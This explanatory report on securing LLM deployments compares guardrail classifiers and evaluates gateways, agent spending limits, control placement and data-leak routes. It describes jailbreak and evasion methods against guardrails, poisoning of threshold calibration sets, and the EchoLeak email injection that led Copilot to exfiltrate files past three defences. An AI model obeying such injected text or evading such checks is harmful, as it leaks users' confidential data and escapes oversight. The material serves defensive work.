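| Test set | Attacks / harmless prompts | DeBERTa at 1% false positives | DeBERTa at 5% | DeBERTa at 10% | LLM Guard at 5% |
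|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar collections** | 109 / 40 | 74% | 94% | 97% | 27% |
| **Harmful requests and everyday instructions** | 384 / 384 | 34% | 52% | 59% | 21% |
| **Injections and harmless look-alikes** | 339 / 339 | 35% | 60% | 64% | 0.3% |
| **Standard injections** | 1,993 / 1,993 | 10% | 29% | 45% | 33% |

DeBERTa's detection rate at 1% false positives fell from 74% on familiar prompts to 10% on standard injections. LLM Guard did worst on the look-alikes, harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. At 5% false positives it caught one attack in 339, and at 1% it caught none. But on standard injections it was the best of the detectors compared at both false-positive rates. Its low score on harmful requests is less surprising, since an injection scanner isn't designed to flag direct requests for something dangerous.

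No method performed best on every test. On the look-alikes, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs had the best overall balance of errors, probably because the attacks in that set used recognisable vocabulary. DeBERTa's results on that set varied widely depending on which prompts the researchers trained it on, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points at 5% false positives.

The small training set probably makes these detectors weaker than a well-funded product, but other features of the study make the figures look too good. The familiar set has only 40 harmless prompts, so one false alarm is a 2.5% false-positive rate, and "1% false positives" means none. For every set, the researchers also used the test set's own labels to find the thresholds for 1%, 5% and 10% false positives. An operator has to fix the threshold beforehand, and the false-positive rate on new traffic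 may be quite different.

In November 2025, Young found a similar fall among ten guardrail models trained by large companies. The best, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Young's totals imply that it caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones. The fall therefore isn't explained by the difference in harmless prompts, which made up more than a third of the public set but only ten of the 145 new prompts.

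One explanation is that the model had seen the public prompts in training. Another is that the new prompts were harder. Many of the new ones presented a harmful request as ordinary business, such as someone claiming to be a supplier and asking how to get into a company's vendor database. A real supplier might ask the same thing, and no classifier can tell the two apart from the wording. The study can't separate these explanations, and with 145 prompts its margin of error is about eight points either way.

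Buyers should care more about how many new attacks a guardrail catches at a false-positive rate they can accept than about how little its performance declines on new prompts. Young recommends choosing mainly by the decline, but a small decline can mislead. The model with the smallest decline, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, fell from 56.2% to 49.7%, so it was consistent mainly because it was poor on both sets. It also misclassified about a third of the harmless prompts.

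Bassani and Sanchez (2025), of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 15 guardrail models in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*. They started with 100 plainly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones that guardrails already handled well, then added typing errors, euphemisms, ciphers and known jailbreaks. Llama Guard 3 8B, the most downloaded of the models and the one Cloudflare has used, missed one of the unaltered unsafe prompts. It missed 20 when an attacker could choose the most effective kind of typing error for each prompt, and 32 when the researchers rewrote the prompts as euphemisms.

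A more technical attack adds meaningless tokens, found by a search, to the end of each prompt. One token fooled the models 44.5% of the time on average, and four tokens fooled every model on at least 81 of the 100 prompts. The search uses the guardrail's internal calculations, so it works directly only on models that an attacker can download. These attacks followed fixed procedures, and attackers who adapt to a particular defence usually do better.

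IBM's Granite Guardian models were the only ones that typing errors barely affected, but they had partly learned to treat bad spelling as a sign of danger. When the researchers replaced one letter in each keyword of the safe prompts, the four Granite models flagged between 19% and 62% of them. A customer typing quickly on a phone could easily be blocked. The models also recognised a well-known jailbreak that wraps a request in layers of fiction, but they flagged most safe requests written the same way. When the researchers reworded the jailbreak but kept its logic, one Granite model missed up to 98% of the unsafe prompts.

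Results for a single product can vary widely between tests. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 99 of the Joint Research Centre's 100 unsafe prompts in their original form, but only 21.8% of the harmful prompts in Young's study. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that the model flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and 54% of injections aimed at agents, with about 10% false positives in each case. Meta trained the model to recognise harmful content, and an injection that asks an agent to forward an email may contain nothing harmful. The shop would have to test the model on its own tickets to learn how well it handles them.

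### What a narrow, well-funded filter can do

The best guardrail results come from Anthropic, whose filters target only attempts to get a model to explain how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues started from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Language models generated example prompts and replies for each subject, and the team created variations by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They then trained one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen replies. The examples on permitted subjects teach the classifiers not to refuse ordinary chemistry.

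The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it far too strict to use.

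A later version was practical, increasing refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. However, this version was not tested in the 3,000 hours of human attacks. The paper's summary reports those hours close to the small increase in refusals, so readers could easily think both describe the same system.

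The 2026 successor by Cunningham and colleagues was both tested by human attackers and found to refuse few requests. A probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an LLM classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found no universal jailbreak. The table compares it with the earlier designs the team tested. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

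| System | Computing cost compared with the previous generation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Previous generation** (separate input and output classifiers) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| **Exchange classifier** | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| **Two-stage cascade** | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| **Final system with probe** | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

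The final system clearly needs less computing power than the exchange classifier, about a fortieth as much. The evidence that it is also harder to break is weaker. At the previous generation's rate, attackers would have found three or four serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. The paper compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but its own table puts the previous generation at 0.073%.

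All the researchers work for Anthropic. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade that the programme had missed. Even so, these filters withstood far more human attack than the general guardrails in the other studies faced, while refusing about one request in 2,000.

This is partly because very few people have a legitimate need for detailed weapons instructions, so harmful and harmless requests overlap less than they do for, say, rudeness or fraud. The remaining overlap mainly affects particular users. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in refusals for chemistry questions, so a chemicals company could fare much worse than the average suggests.

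Someone trying to build a weapon also has a harder task than someone attacking the shop's operations agent. The weapon builder needs many correct and detailed answers, and the tricks that hide a request from a filter can make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such tricks to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The shop's attacker needs only one false refund, and the request can be short and simple.

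It also helped that Anthropic could pay people to attack its filters, retrain the filters on what they found, and read its own model's activations. A general guardrail has to cover many subjects for customers with different rules. The shop could still borrow the approach by listing what its chatbot should and shouldn't discuss, with examples of both, and testing a filter against that list. The filter wouldn't help with a refund request whose legitimacy depends on who sent it.

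### How to set a threshold and notice a failing filter

The simplest way to set the threshold is to start with the number of false alarms the organisation can tolerate. If the shop's chatbot receives 5,000 messages a day and the shop will accept wrongly blocking five of them, the guardrail needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The shop can collect 10,000 recent harmless messages, score them all, and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score. With only 1,000 messages, the threshold would depend on a single one. A small sample can also make a guardrail look more accurate than it is. There were no false alarms among Maiorano's 111 harmless questions, but that result is consistent with a true false-positive rate of almost 3%.

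The next step is to measure the detection rate at that threshold, using attacks written for the deployment rather than copied from public collections. If the rate is too low, loosening the threshold would raise it but bring the false alarms back. *ConformalGuard* recommends rejecting the classifier instead. The shop could then try another one, or flag messages instead of blocking them.

A guardrail's threshold can fail after the underlying model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then switched to another version of the model without changing the probes or thresholds. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case, and fell by at least half in one.

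One common measure of quality is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, too little to alert operators. An update can raise all the scores together, which keeps their order the same but pushes many harmless prompts over the fixed threshold. Operators should therefore check the false-positive rate itself after every update.

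The operator can fix this fairly easily by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. This brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this test. A guardrail that runs as a separate model won't change when the protected model does, but it needs the same check whenever its vendor updates it.

The stored prompts need protection because anyone who can add to them can move the threshold. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so ten planted attacks with very high scores are enough to raise it to their level. After Shire and Kim tried this, the filter flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts, but its false-positive rate would still have looked acceptable to the operator.

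Counting alarms is a poor way to notice missed attacks. If the filter in the million-prompt example stopped catching attacks, daily alarms would fall from 10,890 to 9,990, an 8% drop that the operator could easily mistake for a quiet day. The operator has to send known attacks through the filter regularly and check that it still flags them. These attacks should cover every category the filter is meant to catch, since Shire and Kim found that someone who controls a model update can sometimes weaken detection in one category without disturbing the overall measures.

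## Firewalls and gateways: enforcing rules on traffic

Unlike a guardrail, a firewall can apply rules that don't depend on what a text means, such as who may send requests and how many. A shared gateway can hold the keys to the model provider's service, keep logs and track spending for all three of the shop's deployments in one place. If the deployments connected directly to the provider, each would do this separately.

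The payment company PayPal runs a gateway that serves more than 12,000 developers and handles about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models, according to *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026). Developers and applications present an internal credential, and the gateway adds the provider's key, so an application's leaked settings can't expose that key. The gateway also checks whether the caller may use the requested model and applies spending limits. A caller who requests a forbidden model gets the same "not found" reply as one who requests a model that doesn't exist.

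It also records the cost of every request. An early version kept these records in an in-memory queue and silently lost some when the queue filled up or a user disconnected. The proxy that carries the traffic now writes each record itself, even for refused and interrupted requests.

### Three places for a firewall

Vendors use "firewall" and "gateway" for products in three different places. In September 2026, the network company Fastly launched a separate product for each: one in front of AI applications, one between applications and models, and one for the company systems that agents call (Lagonsin, 2026, *Fastly launches AI firewall & runtime control tools*).

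**In front of the application.** Suppose a visitor asks the shop's chatbot whether a coat comes in green. A web firewall receives the message first. It checks how many messages have come from the visitor's address in the last minute, whether the message is too long and whether it contains a known attack on websites. It may also run a guardrail on the wording before passing the message on. The firewall never receives anything the application adds afterwards, such as retrieved documents.

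**Between the application and the model provider.** An employee asks the document assistant when a supplier's contract ends. The assistant finds three passages and sends them with the question to the model gateway. The gateway identifies the assistant by its credential, checks that the shop has approved the model for contracts and that budget remains, and forwards the prompt with the provider's key. When the reply arrives, the gateway counts the tokens and records the cost. It can also screen the retrieved passages for planted instructions, but it can't check whether the employee was allowed to see the contract unless the assistant passes on that information.

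A tool gateway sits between the agent and its tool servers. When the operations agent requests a €60 refund for Ms Lee, the gateway checks that this agent may use the refund tool, that the request has the right format and that the amount is below the shop's €100 limit, then forwards the call to the payment system. To check the amount, it has to read the body of the request as well as the header. The gateway doesn't receive the conversation that led to the refund, so it can't check whether Ms Lee was billed twice.

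### Limiting what a runaway agent can spend

Runaway cost is the problem a gateway solves most directly, because the gateway only has to add up what the calls have cost and refuse the next one when the total reaches a limit. It doesn't need to detect whether an attack or a fault caused the spending.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. No attacker was involved. A financial company's agent was correcting a ledger when a corrupted value made its formatting tool fail. The agent kept trying to fix the record, made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and ran up a bill of about $50,000.

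*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 overruns from public reports about 21 open-source agent projects. Khan sought out projects with cost problems, so the collection shows that many different systems can overspend but not how often they do.

To see how a limit works, suppose the shop's operations agent needs eight model calls for a typical ticket, at two cents each. It handles 500 tickets on a working day, which costs $80. At 6 pm on Friday, after the day's normal work, one ticket sends the agent into a loop of 250 calls a minute, roughly the rate in the ledger case. Nobody checks on the agent until 6 am on Monday, and no other tickets arrive before then.

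| Limit | When the loop stops | Cost by Monday |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | When someone notices, after 60 hours | $18,000 |
| **60 calls a minute** | When someone notices, after 60 hours | $4,320 |
| **$200 a day** | After 24 minutes on Friday, but it restarts each midnight | $720 |
| **$2 a ticket** | After 100 calls, or 24 seconds | $2 |

The rate limit only slows the loss, while the daily limit stops it until the next day's budget becomes available. Blocks in PayPal's gateway likewise clear automatically when a new day, week or month begins. A daily limit for the whole agent would also delay any legitimate tickets that arrived over the weekend.

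The limit per ticket works best, but the gateway has to identify which ticket each call belongs to. A faulty harness might give every retry a new ticket number and so a new budget. PayPal's gateway can accept a signed credential that contains the spending limit for a whole job, so the software running the job can't raise it. The shop could base its $2 limit on past tickets. If the most expensive legitimate one cost 90 cents, $2 leaves room for an unusual case.

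Spending can still go slightly over a limit, because many gateways record the price of a call only after it finishes. With a limit of *L* and up to *n* simultaneous calls costing at most *m* each, the total can reach almost *L* + *nm*. For example, if the limit is $200 and 20 calls of up to 50 cents each run at once, the shop could spend nearly $210.

A stricter method reserves the highest likely price before each call and returns whatever the call didn't use. Khan's program did this and stayed within its limit in every live test. But by default it reserved four to six times the actual cost, so it could refuse work while money remained. With a single agent, a simple counter using the same estimates did equally well. The method is less reliable for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that a limit on the length of the reply may not cover.

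Limiting the number of calls does not reliably limit spending. In Khan's tests, some call limits let spending reach 1,395% of the intended cap. That cap was only about half a cent, so a few calls could exceed it, but the price of a call also varies in larger deployments. For example, if an agent adds each failed attempt to its prompt, each retry costs more than the last.

A prepaid balance does not limit spending if it refills automatically. In *The token wallet that refilled itself*, Churchill (2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the billing company Maxio, learned that an agent had used $1,000 of tokens in a weekend. Its account charged his card another $1,000 whenever the balance reached zero.

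The gateway's limit also doesn't apply to someone who steals a provider key and uses it elsewhere. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Can Cost Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that such thefts have produced more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges. The shop should therefore set a second limit in its provider account, if the provider offers one. It also needs a limit at the tool gateway for any paid services the agent uses, since the model gateway counts only model costs.

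### Finding AI services that staff use without approval

A gateway records only the traffic that passes through it. If an employee pastes a contract into a free chatbot in a browser, the model gateway has no record of it. The company can look for this in its general web traffic logs, which list the addresses its computers contact. An administrator can compare these addresses with a list of known AI services and ask the people who use unapproved ones what they need them for.

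These logs usually show which service someone used and how much data they sent, but encryption hides what they typed. They may also miss an AI feature inside approved office software, because it can use the same address as the rest of the program. They don't cover an employee's phone on a mobile network, so a ban without an approved alternative could lead employees to use their phones instead.

Company software is easier to check. If the shop blocks all connections to model providers except those from its gateway, each refused connection reveals an application that tried to bypass the gateway.

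### Which actions never reach the gateway

Agents can also go around a tool gateway. For example, if the operations agent can run scripts, a script might contact the payment company directly. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, studied how many of an agent's actions different controls can check. They identified 15 paths by which an action can take effect and compared eight placements:

- no control
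- a gateway for tool servers reached over the web
- the same gateway, with direct outbound connections blocked
- that arrangement, with local tool servers also routed through the gateway
- the harness's own permission checks
- those checks plus a gateway for web tool servers
- a policy engine inside the harness
- the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs rely on to open files, start other programs and use the network

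The table shows the researchers' predictions. The three placements that use the harness share a column because their predicted results are the same. "Depends" means the result varies with the system's setup.

| Path | Gateway for web tools | Gateway for all tool servers, outbound blocked | Checks in the harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool that works only in the harness's memory** | Missed | Missed | Checked | Missed |
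| **Tool that opens files or connections directly** | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| **Starting another program** | Missed | Missed | Checked | Checked |
| **Direct network connection** | Missed | Blocked | Missed | Checked |
| **Request through a local helper program** | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
| **Call to a web tool server** | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| **Call to a local tool server through a pipe** | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
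| **Call to a local tool server through a socket** | Missed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| **Tool that itself calls a tool server** | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| **Handing work to another agent** | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| **Giving a job to a scheduler** | Missed | Missed | Missed | Depends |
| **Program that keeps running after the call ends** | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |
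| **Acting on the model's text without a tool call** | Missed | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| **Using a tool server for something other than a tool call** | Depends | Depends | Missed | Checked |
| **Request from a tool server back to the harness** | Missed | Missed | Missed | Checked |

A gateway for web tool servers is certain to check only one of the 15 paths. Routing local tool servers through it brings that to three. Checks in the harness cover five paths, and checks in the kernel cover 13. Five paths are missed by all checks placed above the kernel, so a company that buys both a gateway and a harness control still won't cover them. The predictions appear inconsistent about two other paths. With a gateway alone, their coverage depends on the set-up, but they are marked "missed" when harness checks are added.

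The kernel covers the most paths but reveals little about what an action means. Its records might show that a program connected to the payment company, but not that it requested €60 for Ms Lee or which tool it used. They also include the activity of unrelated programs on the same machine.

Toyoda and colleagues tested all eight placements with real harnesses and products, including Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit as a gateway. They ran 15 fixed actions in each test and used a separate sensor to record what happened in the kernel. They then compared the sensor's records with the control's own log, because a control can't log an action that never reaches it.

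The results matched the predictions for the gateway and harness placements. Even when the harness's checks and a gateway ran together, they covered only the seven tool calls. The other eight actions, including writing files and accessing credentials, took effect in every run without either control checking them.

The kernel control, ActPlane, checked seven actions and missed eight, including all seven tool calls, because it monitored only some of the kinds of kernel event it could have. The harness missed mostly different actions. Judging by these counts, the two together would have missed only one, a message sent over the network protocol UDP. The researchers recommend combining controls at different layers, but they didn't test this pair together.

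The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table is based on analysis rather than tests. The researchers replayed the actions without a model. This made the tests repeatable, but the results can't show which paths a real agent would use or an attacker would choose. The researchers also didn't test whether the controls made the right decisions. For example, a gateway with a badly written rule could check a false refund and still allow it.

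### How to make an agent use the gateway

The shop should first block direct outbound connections from the machine that runs the operations agent, so the agent can reach the outside world only through the gateways. When Toyoda and colleagues did this, it stopped both of their direct network actions. Mandiant recommends a similar restriction for developers' computers, with all software downloads going through an internal store.

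A list of approved websites can still let confidential data out, because some of those sites accept uploads to anyone's account. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which Mandiant's staff told a company's AI assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise and gave it access to an account they controlled on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The company had approved GitHub, so the assistant was able to copy confidential code to that account. A rule that allowed uploads only to the company's own account could have stopped this.

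The next step is to route local tools through the gateway. A harness often starts a tool server on its own machine and communicates with it through a pipe, so the traffic never crosses the network. Toyoda and colleagues list several gateways, including Bifrost and LiteLLM, that can stand between the harness and such tools. The shop also has to prevent the harness from starting the tools itself and bypassing the gateway.

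Finally, the shop should test its setup with a request that the rules forbid. Toyoda and colleagues began a measurement only after the control had refused such a request and logged the refusal. The shop could have its agent request a €1,000 refund on a test account, then run a script that tries to reach the payment company directly. Both attempts should fail and appear in a log.

Spending limits need the same kind of test. In *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget*, Bertram (2026) sets a token limit at the gateway of Microsoft's Azure cloud service, then checks the usage data to confirm the limit took effect.

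### Should service continue when the firewall fails?

If every request passes through a firewall, a fault in the firewall affects them all. The firewall can fail closed, which stops requests until someone fixes the fault, or fail open, which lets them through unchecked. An attacker who overloads the firewall can therefore shut down the service if it fails closed, or avoid its checks if it fails open.

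Sasidharan and colleagues decided separately for each function how PayPal's gateway should respond to a failure. The gateway refuses a request if it can't check the caller's access or finish a required search for confidential data. If only the software that collects performance figures fails, requests still go through. If new rules fail to load, the gateway keeps using the last working set.

The shop's operations agent should fail closed, because employees can issue urgent refunds by hand, while an unchecked refund may be hard to recover. The chatbot can do less harm, so the shop might let it run without its content filter, or limit it to fixed answers from the help pages, until the filter works again.

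A badly written rule can stop the service even when the firewall works correctly. PayPal therefore introduces new budgets in "shadow mode", in which the gateway lets requests through but records which ones it would have blocked. The shop could run a new limit this way for a week and check whether any legitimate tickets would have been blocked.

### Delay and privacy

Vendrell Farreny and colleagues suggest measuring the delay a firewall adds by how long users wait for a reply to begin. An operator finds the time within which 95% of replies begin, with and without the firewall, and subtracts the second figure from the first.

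Sasidharan and colleagues instead measured the time PayPal's gateway spent on each request before passing it to the model. The median was 4 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took no more than 11. Real delays are likely to be longer because the test used a simulated model, left out the gateway's work on replies and had every simulated user share one credential, which the gateway could check from memory. Content checks also add time.

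Privacy may be a bigger problem. A gateway has to read prompts to screen them, so if a vendor runs it, the vendor can see customers' messages and any retrieved files. The shop should find out how long the vendor keeps this text, who can read it and whether the vendor can leave it out of its request logs. PayPal screens prompts for personal data on its own systems before sending them to an outside provider.

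Using a vendor's gateway also means trusting how it handles each request. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) warns that some gateways may substitute a cheaper model for the one they advertise or silently drop part of a long conversation. Customers have no direct way to detect either change.

The shop could run its own gateway, but it would have to protect a server that holds all its provider keys. In October 2026, attackers published a version of LiteLLM with a back door. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* reports that machines running it probably lost provider keys, database passwords and cloud credentials. The shop could reduce this risk by waiting before installing new versions, and limit the losses by giving the gateway only keys with their own spending limits.

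## How to stop confidential data from leaking

Confidential data can leak from an LLM deployment in four main ways: employees paste it into an outside service, a search shows users files they should not see, injected text makes the model send it out, or someone reads it in stored prompts and logs. A control that prevents one kind of leak may not prevent the others.

| Route | Example at the shop | Control that acts on the cause | What can still leak |
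|---|---|---|---|
| **Pasting** | An employee pastes a supplier's contract into a free chatbot | An approved service, with data-loss prevention (DLP) on the others | Text the software doesn't recognise; anything typed on a private phone |
| **Retrieval** | The document assistant quotes a staff file to a colleague | A permission check at the moment of retrieval | Files whose owners shared them too widely |
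| **Injection** | A planted email makes the assistant put contract terms in an image's web address | No automatic image loading and no free web requests | Data that leaves by a channel nobody noticed |
| **Storage** | A contractor opens a log full of customers' messages | Short retention and few readers | Anything still within the retention period |

### Giving staff a safe place to paste

Data loss prevention (DLP) software recognises sensitive data and blocks or redacts it before it leaves the organisation. Zscaler, a security company that sells DLP software, counted more than 410 million DLP rule violations involving ChatGPT in 2025, about twice as many as the year before (Palmer, 2026, *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*). A violation means only that some text matched a rule, so the total probably includes false alarms and uploads that the software blocked.

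Most of these employees want to finish their work faster, so the shop should first offer an approved service whose contract forbids training on prompts and limits how long the supplier keeps them. It can then apply data loss prevention (DLP) to everything else, including tools that few people think of as AI. Palmer reports that the writing assistant Grammarly accounted for 38% of the data transfers and ChatGPT for 21%.

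Marking a file "Confidential" doesn't stop anyone from uploading it. Erica Toelle of Microsoft told a customer in February 2026 that a label prevents an outside AI tool from reading the file only if the label's settings include encryption. To block the upload, the company needs data loss prevention (DLP) software on the employee's computer. For data that has already leaked, *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) lists steps that include confirming what leaked, preserving the evidence and working out whether the company has to notify anyone.

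### How DLP and redaction recognise data

The simplest method is to match a format, such as 16 digits in a row for a payment card. This also matches many order numbers, but a checksum can rule most of them out. Card numbers follow the Luhn rule. To apply it, the software doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. The number 4111 1111 1111 1111, which payment companies use for testing, gives 30 and passes. Changing the last digit to 2 gives 31, which fails. About one in ten random numbers passes, so a shop with 16-digit order numbers would still get some false alarms.

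Names have no fixed format. A named-entity model is a trained classifier that uses the surrounding words to mark people, companies and places. It can find "Ms Lee" in a ticket, but it may miss an unusual surname or mistake "rose" in a gardening order for a person's name.

With labels, the software checks a tag on the file instead of its text. A rule can therefore exclude a confidential strategy paper that contains no names or numbers, provided someone labelled it. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) describes a control, expected in January 2027, that would keep unlabelled files and emails out of answers in Microsoft's Cowork product if Microsoft's software had already classified them as sensitive.

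Buyers also need to check what each method covers. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and files, DLP can refuse a prompt containing a typed card number. But according to Microsoft's documentation, it can't scan a file uploaded with the prompt, so the same number in a spreadsheet would get through. The rule for labelled items covers emails sent since the start of 2025, but not older ones or calendar invitations. An excluded file can still appear in an answer's citations, where a title such as "Closure of the Leeds warehouse" would reveal the secret.

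### Why a redacted answer can still disclose a secret

Suppose an employee asks the document assistant, "Who should I send the April rota to now that Dana Cole is busy with the audit?" The search finds a memo from the personnel department, and the assistant drafts this reply:

> Dana's job ends on 31 March, so send it to her replacement. Payroll will pay her severance into account 40718852.

The redactor replaces the account number with "[REMOVED]", but the employee still learns that the company is about to dismiss Dana. Removing her name wouldn't help, because the employee supplied it in the question. A rule that searched for the word "severance" would catch this reply but not "Dana won't be here in April", which discloses the same thing.

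The assistant might reveal Dana's dismissal even without the memo. The April rota leaves her out, a job advertisement describes her post, and the IT calendar lists the return of her laptop on 31 March. None of these reveals the dismissal on its own, but a model that summarises them together can infer it. Pattern matching and labels would not prevent this, and neither would a permission check if every employee can open all three.

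Information can also be sensitive for one reader and not for another. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) expresses this as a rule ψ(*a*, *r*), which equals 1 if it is appropriate to disclose fact *a* to someone in role *r* and 0 otherwise. For Dana's dismissal, ψ is 1 for the payroll manager and 0 for the colleague with the rota. A redactor that examines only the text must treat both readers alike, so it will be wrong about one of them.

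Das and Fioretto propose a probe on the model's activations to detect a user's intent to extract private facts, including over several turns of a conversation. This could catch someone who splits a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts. It probably wouldn't have helped Dana, because her colleague wasn't trying to extract private facts.

### Checking permissions when the search runs

A permission-aware search keeps files that an employee may not open, such as a personnel memo, out of the prompt, so the model can't disclose them. The application passes the employee's identity along with the question, and the search covers only files that this employee may open. Before copying a passage into the prompt, the application checks with the file store that the employee still has permission. An instruction such as "do not reveal personnel files" is much weaker, because the memo is already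 in the prompt and the model may fail to obey.

The confirmation step matters because a search index often keeps its own copy of the permissions. If the shop updates that copy every night, an employee who loses access to a folder at 9 am can still find its contents through the assistant until that night's update. Saved answers need the same check, or the application may show one employee an answer it prepared for the personnel manager.

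Copilot already limits each search to content the user has permission to view, but those permissions may be far broader than anyone intended. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes a comedy sketch in which Copilot helps an employee with her goals and tells her that her job ends in February, based on a restructuring file. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John that the company has seen many real cases of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had access.

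Bargury argues that companies relied on files being inconvenient to find. Hardly anyone would search hundreds of old shared folders for a layoff plan, so careless permissions rarely caused trouble, but an assistant can search them all to answer one question. Bargury's company, Zenity, sells monitoring for agents, but Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks in introducing Copilot. The shop should therefore look for folders open to all staff, and for old public links, before it switches the assistant on. It can leave personnel and legal files out of the index until someone has reviewed who can open them.

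### When Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential

Labels can serve as a second barrier behind permissions, but the software that enforces them can fail. On 21 January 2026, customers began reporting that Copilot Chat was summarising emails marked confidential, although they had set DLP rules to block this. In its notice of 3 February (CW1226324), quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. By 10 February Microsoft was rolling out a fix.

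Customers had the labels and rules in place, but Microsoft's software failed to apply them in two folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected, but messages in the inbox may still have been exposed, because a sent reply often quotes the message it answers. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in the affected folders.

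Permissions limited the damage because the emails were in the users' own mailboxes. A support site for National Health Service staff in England posted a notice about the fault. According to TahawulTech, the health service told the BBC that the contents would stay with the people who wrote them and that no patient information had leaked. The fault would have been much more serious if only the label had kept employees from seeing each other's email.

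For documents, Office365ITPros recommends also using Restricted Content Discovery, which hides whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. SharePoint is Microsoft's file-sharing service, so this control wouldn't have contained the failure in email. An earlier test in the right folder might have revealed that failure, and Office365ITPros points out that Sent Items is an obvious place to check.

### EchoLeak: one email and an image

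Permission checks don't stop an attacker who gets the assistant to use an employee's access. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak a company's files. They called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how an attack on Copilot worked. The attacker sends an employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work, the search retrieves the email along with internal files. Copilot follows the instructions and writes confidential details into the web address of an image. When the chat window loads the image, the attacker receives those details, without the employee having to click on anything.

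Copilot had three defences against this, and the researchers found a way past each one.

| Control | Purpose | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| **Injection classifier** | Flag emails that try to instruct Copilot | The email was worded as a request to its human recipient |
| **Link filter** | Remove outside links from replies | The filter missed a less common way of writing a link |
| **List of approved image sources** | Keep the chat window from contacting unknown sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request |

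Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on 11 June. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak shows only that data theft was possible in a widely used product.

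Reddy and Gujral suggest putting tags around text from outside the company and telling the model never to follow instructions inside them. They call this a hard separation, but it still relies on the model to obey. Leaving external email out of the prompt is more reliable, though the assistant then can't answer questions about what a supplier wrote. Administrators have been able to exclude external email in Copilot since August 2026, although the setting is off by default, as Asböck (2026) notes in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*.

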